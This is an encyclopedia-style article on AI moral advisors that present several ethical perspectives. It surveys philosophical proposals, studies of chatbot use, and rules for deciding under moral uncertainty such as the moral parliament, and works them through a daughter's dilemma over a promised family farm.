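# AI moral advisors that draw on several ethical perspectives

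## What a moral advisor with several perspectives is

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do. Some of these systems answer from several perspectives instead of one, and many more that would do so have been proposed. A perspective can be a moral theory such as utilitarianism, an ethical or religious tradition such as Confucianism, or a set of values that some people hold. The proposals come mostly from moral philosophers and computer scientists, and they became practical once chatbots could discuss a personal problem in ordinary language.

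Suppose a daughter promised her dying father that she would never sell the family farm. Years later her brother falls ill, and selling the farm would pay for his medical care. She can sell it, keep it, or lease part of it, which would keep the land in the family and raise some of the money. She asks a chatbot what to do.

An advisor that gives a single recommendation might tell the daughter to sell because her brother's health is at stake, and her father could not have foreseen the illness and would surely have wanted his son to get treatment. An advisor with several perspectives would bring in the same facts but show her more of the moral disagreement among people who accept them. Some would say that her word to a dying man binds her precisely because he can no longer release her from it. Others would say that a promise cannot outweigh a life, or that she should find out what her brother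 wants before deciding. Neither advisor's reply would be worth much if the lease would cover the bills, so a competent advisor of either kind would ask about the money early.

### Theories and traditions

Four theories recur in this field. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, look for the option that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. They would compare how much treatment helps the brother with what the family loses along with the farm. The promise matters to them mainly because of the effects of breaking it, such as the daughter's guilt or her relatives' loss of trust in her.

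Duty-based ethics starts from obligations, such as keeping a promise, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Philosophers also call it deontology and associate it most with Immanuel Kant. A deontologist would not necessarily tell her to keep the farm. The twentieth-century British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that we have several basic duties, including keeping our word and helping others, and that no fixed ranking determines which gives way when they conflict.

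Virtue ethics goes back, in the West, to Aristotle. Its adherents ask what a person of good character, someone honest, loyal, generous and sensible, would do. They care about how a person acts as well as what the person does, so they would judge selling without telling the relatives differently from selling after a frank talk with them, even at the same price. Care ethics grew out of the work of Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s. Care ethicists begin with particular relationships and who depends on whom, so they would want to know what the brother needs from his sister and how much she can manage.

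None of the four perspectives leads automatically to one of the three options. An advisor that presents selling as the utilitarian choice and keeping as the Kantian one simplifies both perspectives.

A tradition such as Confucianism or Buddhism includes claims about right action, along with texts and commentaries, rituals, teachers, communities and a long record of internal argument. A Confucian would probably see the promise as a matter of filial piety, the respect and service that children owe their parents, even after the parents die. But in the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius tells a disciple that a son must oppose his father when the father is in the wrong, so two Confucians could draw on the same sources and disagree about the farm. A Buddhist teacher might spend less time on the three options than on the daughter's grief and her attachment to the land, and might give her a practice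 to take home. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) group Buddhism with Stoicism and Aristotelianism as traditions in which people train for years to acquire practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations. A chatbot can explain a theory fairly in one paragraph, but a paragraph on Buddhism would leave out most of what Buddhists do.

### How the idea arose

The philosophical model for these advisors is the "ideal observer". In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call something right is to say that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it and is consistent. Critics replied that no human being fits the description.

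Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that software could come closer to being an ideal observer, and called it the artificial moral advisor. In their opening example, someone who wants to recycle an empty cup often cannot tell what it is made of or where the contents of a given bin end up, so she falls short of her own standard. The software would gather the facts and recommend the action that best fits the user's moral criteria. Users who could not state their criteria would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would infer rules from their answers.

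Unlike Firth's observer, this advisor has no moral outlook of its own, or only a thin one. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, then this is what you ought to do." Moral experts would add a few basic filters so that it would not, for example, advise anyone to kill or steal. They could also prepare ready-made versions, such as the Catholic and utilitarian ones that Giubilini and Savulescu mention. The advice a daughter got about the farm would then depend on whether she was Catholic or utilitarian. The design accommodates many moral views across its users, but each user mostly gets advice based on her own. The two philosophers did expect that some advice would strike the user as wrong, which might lead her to compare her principles with rival ones. The software could also rank the other options as well as name the best.

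In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) distinguished exhaustive from auxiliary enhancement, a distinction that most later writers use. In exhaustive enhancement, the machine decides and people do as it directs, because of either a brain implant or penalties for disobedience. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine helps people make their own decisions. The philosopher Eric Dietrich took the exhaustive position to its extreme, arguing that humanity should make way for morally superior robots.

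Lara and Deckers had five objections to the exhaustive kind. People disagree about which moral theory should go into the machine. Designers make mistakes, and hardware fails. Computers, in their view, lack the emotional sensitivity that moral judgment requires. A society that obeyed a fixed system could not revise its morals, as earlier societies did over slavery. And people who hand over their moral decisions lose the skill of making them. The third objection has held up least well in practice, since current chatbots pick up on details of a personal story that Lara and Deckers thought a machine would miss, though whether that amounts to moral sensitivity is still a philosophical dispute. The objection about disagreement does not depend on what machines can do, and it leads most directly to advisors with several perspectives.

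They liked Giubilini and Savulescu's auxiliary design only a little better. Once the user has picked her values, all she has to do is accept or reject the advice. She doesn't need to understand how the advice follows from her values, and she has little reason to question those values, especially if she trusts the machine.

Their alternative takes Socrates as its model. The user proposes an answer, the assistant examines it, and the user makes the final decision. If the daughter begins with "I should sell", the assistant might ask exactly what she promised and whether she has a figure for the lease. It might point out that she appeals to family loyalty when she talks about her brother but not her father. It could tell her how the main ethical theories treat promises to the dead, or warn her that she has slept too little to think clearly. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*,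 Lara (2021) developed the plan under the name SocrAI and insisted that the assistant stay neutral about substantive values. It would hold users only to standards of reasoning, such as logic, factual accuracy, clear concepts and an effort to imagine how the other people involved think and feel. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, and IBM's debating program as the technology for it.

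However, if an assistant stays neutral and only asks questions, the daughter never hears the Confucian or utilitarian case made with conviction. To fill that gap, Volkman and Gabriels proposed several AI mentors, each of which presents the view of one tradition.

### Who brings moral questions to chatbots

While philosophers debated designs, people began asking general-purpose chatbots such questions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 6% of these the user wanted guidance on what to do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the guidance conversations, and ethics was one of five topics that made up most of the rest. The ethics share probably understates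 the moral content, because each conversation was labelled only with its most prominent topic. The daughter's question, for example, could easily have been labelled personal finance.

Surveys of narrower groups give higher numbers. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. But half of the participants used chatbots at least daily, compared with only about a quarter of the 5,119 US adults in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey.

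In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) report two US surveys about moral advice, with 695 respondents in total. People who prayed and attended services more often also turned to chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. A general habit of seeking advice accounted for much of this link. More religious respondents sought moral advice more often from sources that were neither religious nor artificial, and people with that habit also asked chatbots. These correlations cannot establish causation, but they are consistent with many people who consult an AI having other advisors too.

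How people phrase their questions matters to anyone who wants to offer them several perspectives. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort personal questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations by whether the user wanted an answer or help in finding one. For example, a user who asks "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" wants an answer, while one who asks how different people might view the boundary wants help in finding one. When users wanted to understand themselves or others, or to judge whether something was right, more than 90% of their prompts asked for the answer. When they were choosing what to do, the share was 44% in one collection and 45% in the other, and the rest asked for options or consequences. Two human annotators agreed with the model on just under three quarters of a test sample, which is decent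 for a task with nine categories but leaves room for error.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed 52 regular users' chat histories from December 2022 to August 2026. When a given person brought a subjective question, the odds that they wanted a judgment, a decision or a finished text rose by about 40% a year. So an advisor that lays out perspectives will often give people something they did not ask for, more so when they want a judgment on their conduct than when they are weighing a decision like the daughter's.

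Some people get many moral judgments from chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes long conversations about spending, dating and careers in which users kept asking questions like "am I doing the right thing". The AI told them what they should and must do, and they often adopted its moral language.

### Four design choices

Anyone who builds an advisor with several perspectives has to decide whether to take them from philosophers' theories, living traditions, the user, or surveys of public opinion. Surveys don't guarantee agreement. Lara and Deckers cite the Moral Machine project, in which researchers put dilemmas about driverless cars to more than two million people and found that judgments varied considerably between cultures. In the farm case, the choice of sources determines whether the advisor represents the religion in which the father raised his children.

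The builder must also decide whether to merge the perspectives or keep them apart. Separate mentors keep each view intact, but the user then has to hold several conversations. A moral parliament merges the views by giving each moral theory delegates in proportion to how probable someone thinks the theory is. The delegates then bargain and vote. They might well settle on the lease, which is acceptable under most of the theories but best under none. The daughter would then have a workable compromise, but perhaps little idea of what each side gave up.

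An advisor can give firm recommendations or none at all, whether it presents several mentors or a single merged answer. Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, distinguish three possible jobs for an advisor: noticing that a situation is a dilemma, presenting it clearly, and settling it. An advisor that does only the second produces a map of options, which sets out the possible actions and the moral reasons for each without recommending one. A related aim, Overton pluralism, is for a single answer to include the whole range of reasonable views on a question.

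That leaves the weighing, which the user, the designer or the machine can do. Tassella and colleagues offer a formal scheme that divides the work. The software learns a score Q for each action a in a situation s under each moral value m, and compares it with the best score that the action could have earned, Qmax. The user sets a threshold for each value, between 0 and 1. An action is acceptable if, for every value m,

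Q(s, a, m) ÷ Qmax(s, a, m) ≥ threshold(m)

and the situation is a dilemma if no action passes.

With invented numbers, selling the farm might score 0.95 on the brother's health and 0.10 on the promise, keeping the farm 0.20 and 1.00, and leasing it 0.60 and 0.70. If the daughter demands at least 0.8 on both values, no option passes and she faces a dilemma. If she lowers both thresholds to 0.6, only leasing passes. If she requires 0.8 on health but accepts 0.10 on the promise, only selling passes. The same facts can therefore produce a dilemma for one user and an easy decision for another. This is intentional, to keep the human in charge of the standard. But she controls only the thresholds. The software supplies the scores, and someone else chose the list of values. If that list had included her own need for a livelihood, leasing might not have passed.

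## Separate AI mentors, each trained in one tradition

The daughter can use thresholds to decide how much her promise counts, but nobody argues with her about what a promise to a dying man is worth. Volkman and Gabriels propose AI mentors that would have that argument with her, each defending its own tradition. They reach this proposal by criticizing the simpler kinds of advisor.

### The case against a single advisor

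Volkman and Gabriels first consider the oracle, a machine that people obey because it supposedly has the right answers. To know that the answers were right, people would need an independent way of checking them, and Volkman and Gabriels think nobody has one. They cite an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, using contraception. Most people condemned it immediately and then looked for reasons, and many kept their judgment after repeatedly failing to justify it. A machine that tracked what people care about in morality would presumably be just as unable to justify its judgment. And if people lose the skill of moral judgment by leaving it to a machine, as Lara and Deckers also feared, nobody will be able to notice the machine's mistakes.

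This argument has a gap, because a student can often see that a teacher's argument is better than her own without already knowing the answer. People could check a machine's moral reasoning in the same way, but only if they were practised at following moral arguments, which is the skill Volkman and Gabriels want to protect.

An advisor that works from the user's own values leaves her in charge, but if those values are bad, it will only help her act on them more consistently. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz therefore wanted an advisor with moral commitments of its own. Volkman and Gabriels reply that such an advisor helps only the people who already share its commitments. For everyone else, they argue, it is again an oracle, to be either obeyed or ignored. They say little about a third outcome, that the advisor might change a user's mind by giving her good reasons. Their own proposal depends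 on this too, but it adds a second mentor that argues against the first.

Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant avoids both problems by holding users only to standards of good reasoning. Volkman and Gabriels think that is too little. They argue that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They also cite the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, who thought a moral theory must be inadequate if any clever adolescent could apply it without a sense of what is worthwhile or serious in life. An assistant that checked only the daughter's facts and logic might find nothing wrong with a plan that ignored what the land had meant to her father.

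They argue from history that people have made moral progress since ancient times by debating others with rival convictions, face to face and through books. Scientists work in a similar way, each favouring a hypothesis and relying on colleagues to expose its errors. Emotion and defiance also contribute to moral progress. Rosa Parks broke the law when she kept her seat on a segregated bus in 1955, and an AI that put consistency with existing rules first would have advised her to give it up. They conclude that designers who want to improve people morally should reproduce this debate, which one neutral machine cannot do. The comparison with science is loose, though, because experiments eventually settle many scientific disputes, while a Stoic and a Confucian have no experiment to settle theirs.

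### How the mentors would work

The system might include a virtual Socrates, a virtual Epictetus, a virtual Confucius and some modern thinkers. A single tradition could have several mentors who disagree with one another. Developers could add mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels count two earlier proposals as modules of this kind: Klincewicz's robots that encourage Stoic habits, and Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin's robots that nudge people towards John Rawls's principles of justice. The mentors would talk with the user and perhaps with each other. The transcript would be like a growing book, with the user as co-author, editor and publisher. The collection would be neutral overall, although each mentor would take a side.

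Volkman and Gabriels see these mentors as tools, closer to interactive books than to people. They don't think the tools would be mentors in the full sense, just as a Facebook friend isn't necessarily a friend. Because a good mentor leaves the decision to the student, the AI mentors would argue for a view of life without ordering anyone to follow it.

Suppose the daughter first consults a mentor built on the teaching of Epictetus, who held that our choices are up to us but land, money and reputation are not. In his *Handbook* he advises people never to say that they have lost something, only that they have given it back, and one of his examples is an estate. The mentor might tell her that losing the farm would do her no real harm, but that breaking her word would, because keeping it is up to her. Epictetus derived duties from roles, so the mentor would ask what being a daughter and being a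 sister each require of her. It might also ask whether she is torn between two duties, or between a duty and her fear of what the relatives will say.

A Confucian mentor would object to treating the land as something on loan, especially if the family has buried its dead there. It might then ask what the father wanted the promise to achieve. When a man asks about filial piety in the *Analects*, Confucius answers, on one common reading, that parents worry most about their children falling ill. A father who felt that way would hardly want his son to go without treatment to keep a field. The mentor might still advise her not to decide alone and, if she has to give up the land, to tell her father so at his grave. Another Confucian mentor could quote a passage that praises a son who keeps to his father's ways for three years after the father's death, and urge her to try the lease first.

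Epictetus and the first Confucian could both accept a sale, but Epictetus sends the daughter to examine her motives, while the Confucian sends her to talk to her family and mourn the farm properly. A table of options would show that the two traditions agree but omit most of what she had learned from them.

### From the Dennett model to single-faith chatbots

In 2023, Volkman and Gabriels thought the technology was nearly good enough for such mentors. They suggested that developers could train GPT-3 on the works of Epictetus and the commentaries on them to get a conversation partner that mostly worked. As evidence, they cited a model that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had made by training GPT-3 on the writings of fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett. They reported that Dennett experts often mistook its output for his own prose, although it was not repeating his sentences.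 GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the experiment matters mainly as history. It also tested whether readers could tell the model's writing from Dennett's, and a model that imitates a philosopher convincingly could still teach poorly.

Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, knew of no tool developed specifically to improve people morally. Single-faith chatbots have a different purpose, but they come close to one of Volkman and Gabriels's modules. Raza Merchant founded hyder.ai, a chatbot for Shia Muslims that draws on Shia sources, history and scholarship. He told Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, that general-purpose chatbots had plenty of information about Islam but often lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Where scholars' interpretations or rulings differ, hyder.ai is supposed to make that clear and identify the relevant scholarly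 position, so that users do not take one opinion as binding on everyone. This is Merchant's description of his aims, not a test result.

A single-faith chatbot can mark disagreements within its tradition, which is cheaper and easier to use than a set of rival mentors for that tradition. But the user only reads a summary of each position, whereas Volkman and Gabriels want her to hear someone defend it. She also doesn't hear from a Stoic or a utilitarian, and the pluralism Volkman and Gabriels promise depends on having mentors from other traditions.

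Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, said that a group that trains a model to represent its religion gains authority over how users understand that religion, and that users' trust grows as they return. The same would be true of whoever built the virtual Confucius. This concern is separate from how fairly language models portray traditions in general.

### Measuring whether the mentors help

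Volkman and Gabriels would judge the mentors' success by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively someone takes part in moral conversation, which is how teachers judge philosophy students. Whichever option she chooses after some weeks with the mentors, the daughter should be able to tell her brother plainly what she is going to do and answer an uncle who objects. She should also see that more is at stake than money, and notice if her brother feels guilty about being the reason for a sale.

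The standard suits people who disagree about the right answer, but it favors articulate people, who can talk well about morality and still behave badly. Berber argues that any method of moral enhancement, including one that works on people's reasoning, should eventually show in their behavior. Volkman and Gabriels acknowledge that whether an AI mentor could exercise students' minds enough to improve them is an empirical question.

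A classroom experiment at the South Korean university KAIST comes fairly close to their design. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 science and engineering undergraduates into groups of three to discuss the ethics of a smart contact lens that records memories. Three AI participants, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, joined every group. One spoke for care ethics as a social welfare student, one for duty-based (deontological) ethics as a philosophy student, and one for a pragmatic ethics of workable solutions as an engineering student. A fourth AI moderated. The researchers wrote instructions for each character instead of training separate models. They used characters because simply telling the model to adopt a deontological perspective had often produced vague answers.

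Afterwards the students rated themselves as much more aware of ethical issues and better at reasoning about consequences, with effect sizes of 1.43 and 1.28 (0.8 counts as large). However, the ratings were taken before and after a single session, and an hour's discussion of ethics with anybody might have raised them. They are also little evidence of cogency or profundity. One student described something closer to what Volkman and Gabriels had in mind. While looking for solutions, the student kept wondering whether the care ethicist would be satisfied with them.

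The students rated their human classmates above all three AI participants for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence on their thinking. They complained that the AI participants agreed with nearly everything, whatever ethics they were supposed to represent, and objected only to extreme claims, such as that engineers need not care about ethics. The AIs also gave too little of the reasoning behind their opinions. Some of this was probably due to the set-up. Seo and colleagues limited each message to 150 characters and told the AIs to contribute ideas that nobody had raised yet, which made sustained argument difficult. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one allowed to write longer messages might argue better. Still, the purpose of having several mentors is for them to challenge the user and each other, which they can't do if they give way at once.

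Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that people develop critical judgment by meeting resistance, for example from good friends and teachers who question their ideas, and that an advisor that mainly affirms what they already think removes this resistance. Richter adds that researchers need to test carefully whether advisors that provoke reflection do any better.

One experiment suggests that a chatbot must do more than disagree with people to improve their arguments. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 university students discussed for ten minutes how to program a driverless car that must endanger either its passenger or pedestrians. Some groups had three people. In the others, a supportive or contrarian GPT-5 chatbot posing as a student replaced one of them. With the supportive chatbot, participants gave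 a reason or a qualification for an average of 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in the all-human groups. With the contrarian chatbot, the figure was 77%, almost the same as in the all-human groups. People seldom changed their final choice in any condition.

These chatbots differed in temperament and did not represent moral traditions. The study also measured whether people gave reasons, not whether they understood the other side. But giving reasons is a rough sign of cogency, and the friendly chatbot increased it while the critical one did not, so a mentor may need to be friendly even when it disagrees.

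Debates between the mentors can also mislead users, who may assume that the winner had the better case. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had AI agents debate 131 moral dilemmas about relationships, and varied each agent's age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. These traits affected the agents' initial positions and the outcomes of the debates, and ideology and personality had the strongest influence. A virtual Confucius could therefore win against a virtual Epictetus because of the personality that a developer gave him.

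### Neutrality, authority and difficulty

Lara defended neutrality two years before Volkman and Gabriels attacked it, but his arguments bear on the dispute. He considers the charge that a neutral assistant would train people to argue well for anything, like the sophists whom Socrates opposed. He answers that requiring consistency, clear concepts and factual accuracy already rules out many widely held moral positions. He welcomes the survival of several incompatible ones, because people can more easily reach their own judgments when an assistant sets out the widest range of defensible views without favouring any. They may also give up a mistaken belief more readily if they have no reason to suspect the assistant of promoting a doctrine.

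He wanted the assistant to have no human or animal form and not to imitate users' emotions, because people who grow attached to a machine become dependent on it or easier to manipulate. A virtual Epictetus with an attractive personality is a hazard by that standard. Volkman and Gabriels can answer that users protect themselves from a mentor committed to one tradition by also listening to mentors from others, as readers do with books.

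Both sides want the daughter to meet several moral views and make up her own mind, but they differ over whether she should hear the views described or defended. Lara's tests would not decide the daughter's case, because a utilitarian and a Confucian could both pass them if they were consistent and well informed. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* Volkman and Gabriels cite, gave a reason for preferring defenders when he argued that people must hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them. An AI mentor can speak with conviction, but it is doubtful that it believes anything, so it only partly meets Mill's demand.

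Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, are less concerned with neutrality than with how people learn from advice. When a man tells a friend that it is raining, she defers to him, and her knowledge is only as reliable as his word. If he points at the window instead, he inspires her to look for herself, and she no longer depends on him. They think deference is a bad way to learn morality, for three reasons. Someone who knows that an act is wrong but not why cannot handle new cases. People owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment rather than rely on other people's. Virtue also takes practice, which people don't get by deferring.

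Landes and colleagues hold that an advisor improves people only if it improves their motives, and they expect "inspiration machines" to do this better than "authority machines". They recommend the Socratic assistant, but their distinction leaves room for mentors that state strong opinions. On their account, even a flat assertion can inspire if the user treats it as a claim to examine. Users are more likely to do this when mentors contradict one another, since nobody can obey all of them. A user could still pick one and obey it, and a believer who consults a chatbot for her own faith may want to do that.

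The opposite danger is that users dismiss the advisor. Landes and colleagues say that an inspiration machine needs enough standing for people to take its suggestions seriously. In the KAIST experiment, the AI participants easily lost that standing. When the care ethicist proposed putting an LED in the contact lens, one student trusted it less, but said the same mistake would have been understandable from a human social welfare student.

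Volkman and Gabriels acknowledge that a "bewildering array" of perspectives may make moral improvement harder. They say that making things harder is a philosopher's proper role, because people become skilled by struggling with questions. A conversation may even end in *aporia*, the unresolved puzzlement in which several of Plato's dialogues finish. Berber, however, thinks that so many conflicting views could leave people indecisive, or convince them that morality is relative or that no moral principle is valid. The mentors would also have the same weaknesses as ordinary moral education, which is slow and loses people who lack the motivation to persist.

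The philosophers' answer suits a student who has a semester to think. It works less well for the daughter, who has to pay for treatment soon and could reach the deadline understanding her problem better but still undecided. It might have been best for her to talk with the mentors before her brother fell ill, as people train for other emergencies, but few people will study promises to the dead before they need to.

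Berber suggests choosing the tool according to how settled a person's view is. On animal rights, for example, people with no settled view could consult the mentors, people who doubt the view they hold could use the Socratic assistant, and people who are convinced could use Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which applies the user's own values. This assumes people can tell which kind of help they need. The scheme also sends the most convinced people to the advisor least likely to challenge them. If Volkman and Gabriels are right about how moral progress happens, those people would gain the most from arguing with a mentor from another tradition.

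## Weighing moral theories by credence in a moral parliament

After several conversations with the mentors, the daughter may find each of them partly right. She leans towards judging her options by their results, but she cannot dismiss the promise, and she keeps thinking about the care ethicist's questions about her brother. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. They have proposed several rules for reaching a decision despite it, including one based on an imagined parliament of moral theories.

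### Doubt about principles

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what matters morally, so more facts would not remove it. A prospective tenant could tell the daughter how much a lease would bring in, but nobody could tell her in the same way whether a promise still binds her after the man she made it to has died.

Catholic theologians argued over how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts. The Jansenists thought people should avoid any action with even a small chance of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers gave the problem sustained attention only after Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000.

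Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that moral uncertainty is a problem at all. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. If promises to the dead are binding, the daughter ought to keep the farm even if she doubts that they are. Weatherson adds that a good person cares about her brother and her father, and that caring about "doing right" as such is a kind of fetish. Their opponents reply that people have only their uncertain beliefs to go on, and that a person who does what she believes is right deserves some credit. An advisor has a further reason to side with the opponents, because telling someone to "follow the correct theory" is useless if she doesn't know which theory is correct.

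Most of the rules use two kinds of numbers. The daughter's credence in a theory is how likely she thinks the theory is to be correct. An option's choiceworthiness is how good or right it is according to a given theory. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Theory | Credence | Sell | Keep | Lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Duty | 0.35 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Care | 0.25 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

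The assumptions here are that the lease would pay for most of the treatment and would depart from the promise without breaking it. Care ethics favours the lease because the brother gets help and the family keeps its gathering place.

### Following a favourite, averaging and ranking

The simplest rule, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Under this rule the daughter sells, ignoring the other two theories even though she gives them a combined credence of 0.60.

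A similar rule, "my favourite option", is to choose the option most likely to be morally permissible. If each theory permits only its top-scoring option, selling has a 0.40 chance of being permissible, keeping 0.35 and leasing 0.25, so she sells under this rule too. The two rules can also recommend different options. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to a view that adds the welfare of vertebrates, 10% to one that adds all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. Her favourite theory leads her to the pie, which she would enjoy most. The clams are most likely to be permissible, at 50%, because both the vertebrate view and the pork prohibition allow them.

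Neither rule takes account of how much is at stake. If only human welfare counts, Kira loses a little pleasure by ordering the curry. If animals count, she may be paying for the slaughter of a creature that matters. The rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness" includes the stakes by averaging:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over theories of (credence × score)

Selling the farm scores 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5. Keeping it scores 4.0 and leasing it scores 7.25, so the rule favours leasing. For Kira, the rule would probably favour the curry, the only dish to which none of her four views strongly objects. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the fullest defence of this rule. The rule's main attraction is that it treats doubt about morality as most decision theorists already treat doubt about facts.

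Many theories do not assign scores to options. A Kantian sorts actions into those that satisfy the moral law and those that violate it, and has no view on whether murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Other theories rank options without measuring the distance between them. Philosophers have borrowed voting methods, such as the Borda count, to combine rankings. With three options, the one a theory ranks first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0, and each theory's points are weighted by the credence in that theory. Selling gets 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05, keeping gets 0.70 and leasing gets 1.25, so leasing wins again.

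Adding a near-identical option can change which option wins the Borda count, a problem an advisor could easily run into. Suppose the advisor adds a fourth option, selling to a second buyer at a slightly lower price, and all three theories rank it just below the original sale. First place is now worth 3 points. Selling to the first buyer rises to 2.05 and the lease gets only 1.85, so the daughter should sell, although she has only learned of a worse way to sell. The expected choiceworthiness of the original options would not change. A programmer could count near-identical options as one, but would then have to decide which options are near-identical.

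### How the parliament votes

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He first described it publicly in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (Bostrom, 2009), calling it a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. Each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the credence it is given, and the delegates bargain and then vote. In the farm case, a parliament of 100 would have 40 delegates for consequentialism, 35 for duty and 25 for care.

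In Newberry and Ord's preferred version of the moral parliament, the delegates believe that decisions are made by proportional chances voting, a lottery in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. They negotiate and vote accordingly, but no lottery takes place, and the option with the most votes wins.

The delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins. If they knew this, a group with 51 of the 100 seats could ignore everyone else. In a lottery, even 10 votes carry a 10% chance of an outcome that the majority may dread, so the majority has a reason to bargain with small groups. No lottery is actually held because it would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supported. Real politicians would soon discover the deception, but we can assume that imaginary delegates never do.

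Suppose the farm delegates all intend to vote for their own first choice. They then expect a lottery with a 40% chance of selling, 35% of keeping and 25% of leasing. This lottery is worth 5.75 to the consequentialists (0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 7), 5.25 to the duty delegates and 5.1 to the care delegates. Leasing for certain would give them 7, 7 and 8, so each group prefers it to the lottery, and they agree to vote for it. Other bargains are possible, such as letting a few votes go to selling. But the lease gets at least three quarters of the votes in any bargain that all three groups prefer to the lottery and could not improve further for everyone.

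The agreement has to be binding. If the others kept their word and voted for the lease, the consequentialists could secretly vote to sell and expect 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 7 = 8.2 instead of 7. The duty delegates would be tempted in the same way. If everyone cheated, they would again face the gamble they all wanted to avoid. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that delegates are honest, just as they can stipulate that delegates are ignorant, and they suggest setting aside some other problems of strategic voting this way.

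So far the parliament has only reproduced the result of averaging. Newberry and Ord argue that it also finds compromises that averaging misses, as a simpler version of the farm case shows. Suppose the daughter considers only consequentialism, at 0.65, and duty, at 0.35, and both score the lease at 6. Selling has an expected choiceworthiness of 6.5 and leasing 6, so averaging favours the sale. In the parliament, the consequentialists would refuse a guaranteed lease, because the lottery is worth 6.5 to them. But they would accept a deal in which a quarter of all votes go to selling and the rest to leasing. That deal is worth 7 to them and 4.5 to the duty delegates, who could otherwise expect only 3.5. The lease then wins with three quarters of the votes. The consequentialists end up with 6, which is less than they expected from the deal and less than selling would have given them. They accept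 the deal only because they don't know the real voting rule. Someone who finds the compromise attractive anyway will count this in the parliament's favour, while an expected-choiceworthiness maximiser will see a decision reached by deceiving the delegates of the more probable theory.

### Bargaining without a vote

The parliament leaves open which bargain the delegates will strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. The theories settle on the option with the highest value of

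product over theories of (score − fallback score) ^ credence

The fallback score is what a theory would get if negotiations failed. One candidate is the worst available score under each theory, which in the farm case is 0 for consequentialism, 0 for duty and 2 for care. Selling gives duty no gain over its fallback, so its product is zero. Keeping the farm also has a product of zero, because it gives consequentialism no gain. The lease gives gains of 7, 7 and 6, and its product is about 6.7. The product falls sharply when an option leaves one theory with almost no gain, while an average can stay high if the other theories gain enough.

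The lease also wins if the fallback is the lottery over first choices. But there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose the fallback, and in other cases that choice can decide the outcome.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found another oddity in the case of a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in that position want to split the money. Under the Nash formula, splitting it can score higher than giving it all to one cause, but tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything scores just as well. Few of these people would be equally happy with the coin toss. In 2019 the two philosophers tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness, and they have since called the choice an open question.

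In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining method that supports dividing donations in proportion to credence in each moral theory. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The method suits money better than promises, because the daughter must either keep hers or break it.

### Comparing theories, and the danger of fanaticism

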